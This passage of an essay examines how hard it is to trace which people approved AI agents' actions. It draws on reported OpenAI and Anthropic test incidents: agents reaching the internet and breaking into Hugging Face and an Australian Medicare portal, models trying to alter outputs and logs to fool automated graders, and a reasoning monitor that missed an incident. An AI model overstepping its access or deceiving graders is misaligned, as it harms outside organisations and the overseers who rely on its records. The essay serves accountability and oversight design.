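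This kind of failure is easier to correct than an unwritten approval, because the record survived and only the search for it failed.

### Decisions before the first prompt

Critics could still object that an agent's log starts too late. It normally begins when a person or program gives the agent a task. By then, somebody has decided to run the agent and settled what it can access and who will monitor it, often in meetings and calls outside the agent's software. Even a log that is perfect from the prompt onwards could therefore omit the most senior people in the chain, just as the 02:14 line omits the director.

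#### OpenAI's test runs

OpenAI's report is a good test of this objection because it covers people and agents over the same weeks. It gives exact times for the agents' actions but refers to the people only as teams and roles.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI states about people | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Which team, whom it told, and what anyone decided |
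| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop the run | Who received the advice and who decided to continue |
| 5–6 July | Responders took a compromised internal service offline and added restrictions | Who judged the restrictions sufficient |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | Who approved the restart, or whether it needed approval |
| 19 July | Responders began stopping the runs after another alert | Who gave the order |

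The entry for 27 June records advice but no decision. A running test continues until somebody stops it, so perhaps nobody had to approve continuing this one, which resembles silent acquiescence. The restart on 7 July is different because somebody had to start the evaluations again. Agents reached the public internet the next day, so if anyone approved the restart, that person may be the most important one missing from the account.

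OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not see the significance of the message board in early July. But the responders had already connected the board with the test on 27 June. Both statements can be true if the information never reached the leaders, or reached them without an explanation of why it mattered. The on-call team's messages could show which happened, but the report doesn't quote any.

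The report is no more specific about who approved network access. Some workloads were supposed to run without internet access, while others could browse through a controlled service. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, but doesn't identify who made that decision. It also says its checks of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work and not on research runs. An outsider can't tell whether somebody decided to leave research runs out or nobody considered them. OpenAI believes the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

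There are fair reasons for these omissions. OpenAI limited the report to technical lessons and says it is reviewing its processes separately. Naming the on-call staff could also expose junior employees to blame for choices their superiors had shaped. But the company could have given job titles, or described what approval such a test needed. Its plan of action includes clarifying "decision rights" over pausing runs, isolating systems and approving their restoration, which suggests these were not clear enough in July. OpenAI says its safety governance bodies reviewed the fixes, but doesn't say whether any of them had reviewed the test beforehand.

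Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report by saying that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An outside reader can hardly tell from the published evidence which people or teams at OpenAI did so.

#### Anthropic and its testing partner

Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments in which the Claude models broke into real systems. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says neither company knew the connection was open.

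If that is right, an investigator trying to find out who approved the internet access may find that nobody did. Each side may have believed that the other had closed the connection. Or somebody at Irregular may have chosen the setting for a reason and thought Anthropic had agreed. The contract, the test specification and the emails between the companies would help distinguish these possibilities, but Anthropic's July account quotes none of them.

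The agents' logs would not be enough to answer the question. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, but in that test it had internet access by design. The transcripts in both cases would contain a model contacting outside sites, even though people had made different decisions beforehand about internet access.

Anthropic gives precise dates for its response. It began its review and stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, although it had reached only two of the three organisations by the time it published. It does not name who ordered the halt, who approved the tests, or who should have checked the connection. It says that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped, but not who decided to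 do without it.

Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which staff examine a failure without trying to punish individuals. People may speak more openly under this approach, so the company may well know more about the human decisions than it has published. An internal account could name who decided what without blaming anyone.

An outside inquiry may recover some of this. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks and to let its employees share confidential information with the investigators. The inquiry at OpenAI by Wijk and colleagues had a narrower remit, the agents' behaviour. Interviews matter here, as they did for the Church Committee, because some decisions survive only in people's memories.

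For future tests, a company could require a launch record, in which a named person signs for the run's purpose, network access, monitoring and the date the permission ends before the run starts. The software would not start without that signature. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and a signed record of that check would give an investigator a name. But like a written presidential finding, a launch record only identifies whoever accepted formal responsibility, and that person may have acted on a superior's instructions.

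#### The GTG-1002 campaign

A launch rule would not bind people who use an agent for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to attack other organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*, the AI did up to 90% of the intrusion work. Human operators set high-level goals, which the AI broke down into tasks.

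Anthropic ran the model, so it could study the attack from the attackers' side, which victims can seldom do. The logs showed where operators had approved steps, but not who had given the operators the task. An official could have chosen the targets without using Claude.

Calling the operators "state-sponsored" is a judgment about who backed them. The approvals alone could not support it, because a private gang could have approved the same steps in the same way. The label also identifies only a government, not an office or a person. The approvals don't reliably identify the operators either, because each one is tied to an account, and a spy has good reason to open an account under a false name.

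The approval trail breaks at the same point in both kinds of case, but for different reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic could ask their own staff who approved a test, but Anthropic had no such access to the people behind GTG-1002, so it could use its own logs to trace the chain only as far back as the start of the session.

### Rules that approve automatically

Standing authority is probably more common with agents than with people, because an agent that has to ask about everything saves little time. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for computer security, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones. Another 24% kept people involved in most tasks, and 13% reported full autonomy.

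In the largest group, somebody must have decided what counts as low risk, and that person had more influence over what the agents could do than anyone who later answered a prompt. An ordinary log may not show this decision, as with the catch-all "config" value in Claude Code's log.

This gap is among the easiest to close. Automatic-approval rules are usually text, and programmers already use tools that record who changed each line, when, and who reviewed the change. The system could store a hash of the rules in force with each automatic approval. An investigator could then trace the deletion to the rule that allowed it and find out who wrote that rule.

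Knowing who wrote each rule doesn't always identify who permitted an action. Suppose the platform lead lets agents archive any database that nobody has opened for 90 days, and a colleague lets them delete anything in the archive. Together, the rules let an agent delete an important but rarely used database without asking, a result neither person considered when writing their own rule.

### Borrowed identities

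A log entry can also name someone or something that did not act. For example, many of OpenAI's research runs shared a single credential for an internal software store, so the credential alone could not identify which run had made a request. OpenAI lists poor attribution of network activity among the risks its controls were meant to reduce, but the shared credential made attribution harder. The company removed it from new runs on 5 and 6 July.

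Survey evidence suggests the problem is widespread. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes the same survey but says they can't distinguish the two "very clearly", which is a weaker claim because it could include organisations that usually can. *AI Agent Overload* also reports that 43% use shared or generic service accounts for agents, and that 31% have agents that sometimes operate under a human user's identity. In organisations where agents do this, an action logged under a person's name may have been taken by an agent using their login.

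The alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. Aembit, which sells software for managing this kind of access, commissioned the survey.

#### The 28% figure

Another survey produced a figure that bears directly on approval chains. Strata, a company that sells identity software, says that only 28% of organisations can reliably trace what their agents do back to "a human sponsor" in all their environments. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the full answers:

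| Can the organisation trace agent actions? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Yes, in all environments | 28% |
| Only in some environments | 46% |
| Not at all | 9% |
| Unsure | 16% |

The alliance's wording also differs, because it reports tracing actions to "a human or system". The 28% may therefore include organisations that can trace an action only as far as another program, and the share that can always trace actions to a person may be smaller. However, nearly three-quarters could trace actions in at least some environments.

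Strata paid for the survey, helped write the questionnaire, and has an interest in finding a problem that its products address. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) did the analysis itself. It collected 285 responses online in September and October 2025, so the figure is already old for such a fast-changing field. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but nothing indicates that this sample was random. Respondents also judged their own abilities, and nobody tested whether they could trace an agent's action to the person behind it.

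Even a perfect score would measure only whether actions can be traced, not whether anyone approved them. An organisation might trace every action to the employee who owns the agent, even if that employee had never heard of the action.

Tokens that identify both the agent and the person it acts for would distinguish the agent's deletions from the engineer's, but they would not show whether the engineer wanted the agent's deletions.

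### Approved steps and unapproved outcomes

A person can consider every step and still never consider the result. Suppose the engineer approves three requests from the clean-up agent on different days:

1. Move the customer database to cheaper storage.
2. Delete backups more than 30 days old.
3. Empty the cheaper storage.

Each request could be reasonable when the engineer sees it. But if nobody has made a new backup since the move, the three approved actions can together destroy every copy of the data by day 31. The log would then contain a genuine approval for each action, even though nobody had approved the loss of the data.

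Surapani and colleagues call for "aggregation bounds", limits on what a series of individually permitted actions may add up to. After reviewing 89 sources, they list these among the main unresolved problems in controlling agents. A human record can have the same gap, but an agent can take hundreds of permitted steps before anyone checks their combined effect.

OpenAI's tests suggest that the problem also affects the people who set up a run. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. Different people may have chosen the tasks, the time limits and the shared software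 store. If so, each could have made a sensible choice without anyone approving the combination.

A person could approve an outcome and its limits in advance, such as "at least one usable copy of every customer record must remain", and software could check each step against those limits. This would have stopped the third request in the example. It works only for harms that someone thought to exclude and that software can measure, which is probably why the general problem remains open.

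### Chains that break between companies

When an agent's actions cross from one company to another, each company may hold half of the record. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. The companies could connect the two halves only after Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and said that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

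The shared identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would make such matching much easier between companies that cooperate, such as a travel agency and an airline. It would help less with an intrusion, because an agent that enters a system without permission may not pass on an identifier, and the victim's software may not record one. The better safeguard then is an independent log of everything that leaves the agent's own network, and a quick way to contact the other company.

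#### Who knew about the Medicare portal

The second of these was missing when an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had been researching public spending on medicine. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

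Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* has the most detailed timeline. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released on 23 November after a senator asked for them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting, adds several later dates. The table uses Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
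|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal, and neither organisation appears to notice |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily check |
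| 14 September | The team starts to verify the report, and its head alerts other technology executives |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese's announcement makes the breach public |

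Press reports give the delay before OpenAI's email as 84 days, counting from the breach on 18 June, US time, to the email on 10 September, Australian time. In a single time zone, the delay is 83 days. The difference matters little here, but a one-day error could reverse the apparent order of an approval and an action.

The agent's activity was on record from June, but nothing shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about it before August. An investigator therefore can't assume that the company learned of an event on the date it was logged. On the Australian side, emails and texts show who knew and when, sometimes to the minute. OpenAI's side of the public timeline has far fewer entries, and nobody outside the company can say who decided to wait four weeks after the security team had documented the breach. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed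 account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

It isn't clear when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, learned of the Medicare breach. According to Bot Mutiny, Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister, said Altman did not mention it when they met earlier in September. Altman may not have known, or he may have chosen to wait. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models on 16 September, none of which appeared to cover Medicare. The company's policy allows slower publication when an incident affects an outside party, so the omission is only weak evidence that anyone meant to hide the breach.

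The public accounts also leave out who gave the agent its task. Albanese attributed the work to OpenAI's research team, and the company called it an internal evaluation. As with the Hugging Face tests, the accounts show the lower part of the chain but not who approved the run.

### An agent's word that someone approved

An agent might tell another agent, or write in its own log, that "the engineer has approved this". If the statement isn't checked, whoever reads it can take a mistaken or invented approval as fact and repeat it. There is less evidence for this gap than for the others. The closest examples in these incidents are statements models made about their situation, not about a person's consent.

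In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It later regretted making such strong claims based on Claude's stated beliefs. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its statements about a simulation therefore did not reliably show why it acted.

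Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake closer to a false approval. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched and the model could reach it. It almost never questioned that assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. So at least part of the problem was an assumption about permission that the model could have checked.

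Automated reviewers can also accept an agent's account too readily. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. One of the AI readers that Wijk and colleagues used made a similar error by counting other agents' approval in an agent's favour.

Records that the agent can't alter solve part of the problem. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to change their outputs or message logs to deceive automated graders, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that graders and monitors ultimately see. Those logs can establish what an agent did, but a statement by the agent that "the engineer approved" still has to be checked against an approval that the engineer signed. Requiring that signature before a service acts would close most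 of this gap, as long as the agent didn't write the description that the engineer signed.

### A signed approval for the 02:14 deletion

Suppose the company in the database example had required the engineer to approve the exact deletion by signing on a phone, and the database had checked the signature before deleting anything. The signature would recover only some of the links in the chain.

| Link in the chain | Would the signature recover it? | What else would help |
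|---|---|---|
| Platform lead decides that one engineer is enough | No | A dated history of the rules, with authors |
| Director tells the engineer to go ahead | No | The phone bill for the contact, and testimony for what the director said |
| Engineer's key approves this deletion | Yes | Nothing more for the key, though someone else could have used it |
| Engineer understands that the data is still needed | No | What the screen displayed, and how long the engineer looked |
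| Agent sends the command that the engineer approved | Yes | The database's own record of the command |

The signature might even have prevented the deletion, because an engineer who saw "customers" on the screen could have stopped. But if the deletion went ahead, the signature could make the inquiry less fair. It would be very strong evidence against the engineer and none against the director, and a hurried investigator might take proof of whose key was used as proof of who made the decision.

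The company could also require the director's signature. That would record the director's consent, but a more senior executive could still have phoned the director. Each extra signature extends the record one level higher without showing whether anyone above that level was involved. It also adds another person who may sign without reading.

An easier change would be to add a field where the engineer names anyone who asked for the deletion. The entry would be an unverified claim that someone else approved, so the software should ask the director to confirm it. An empty field would mean little unless engineers normally filled it in.
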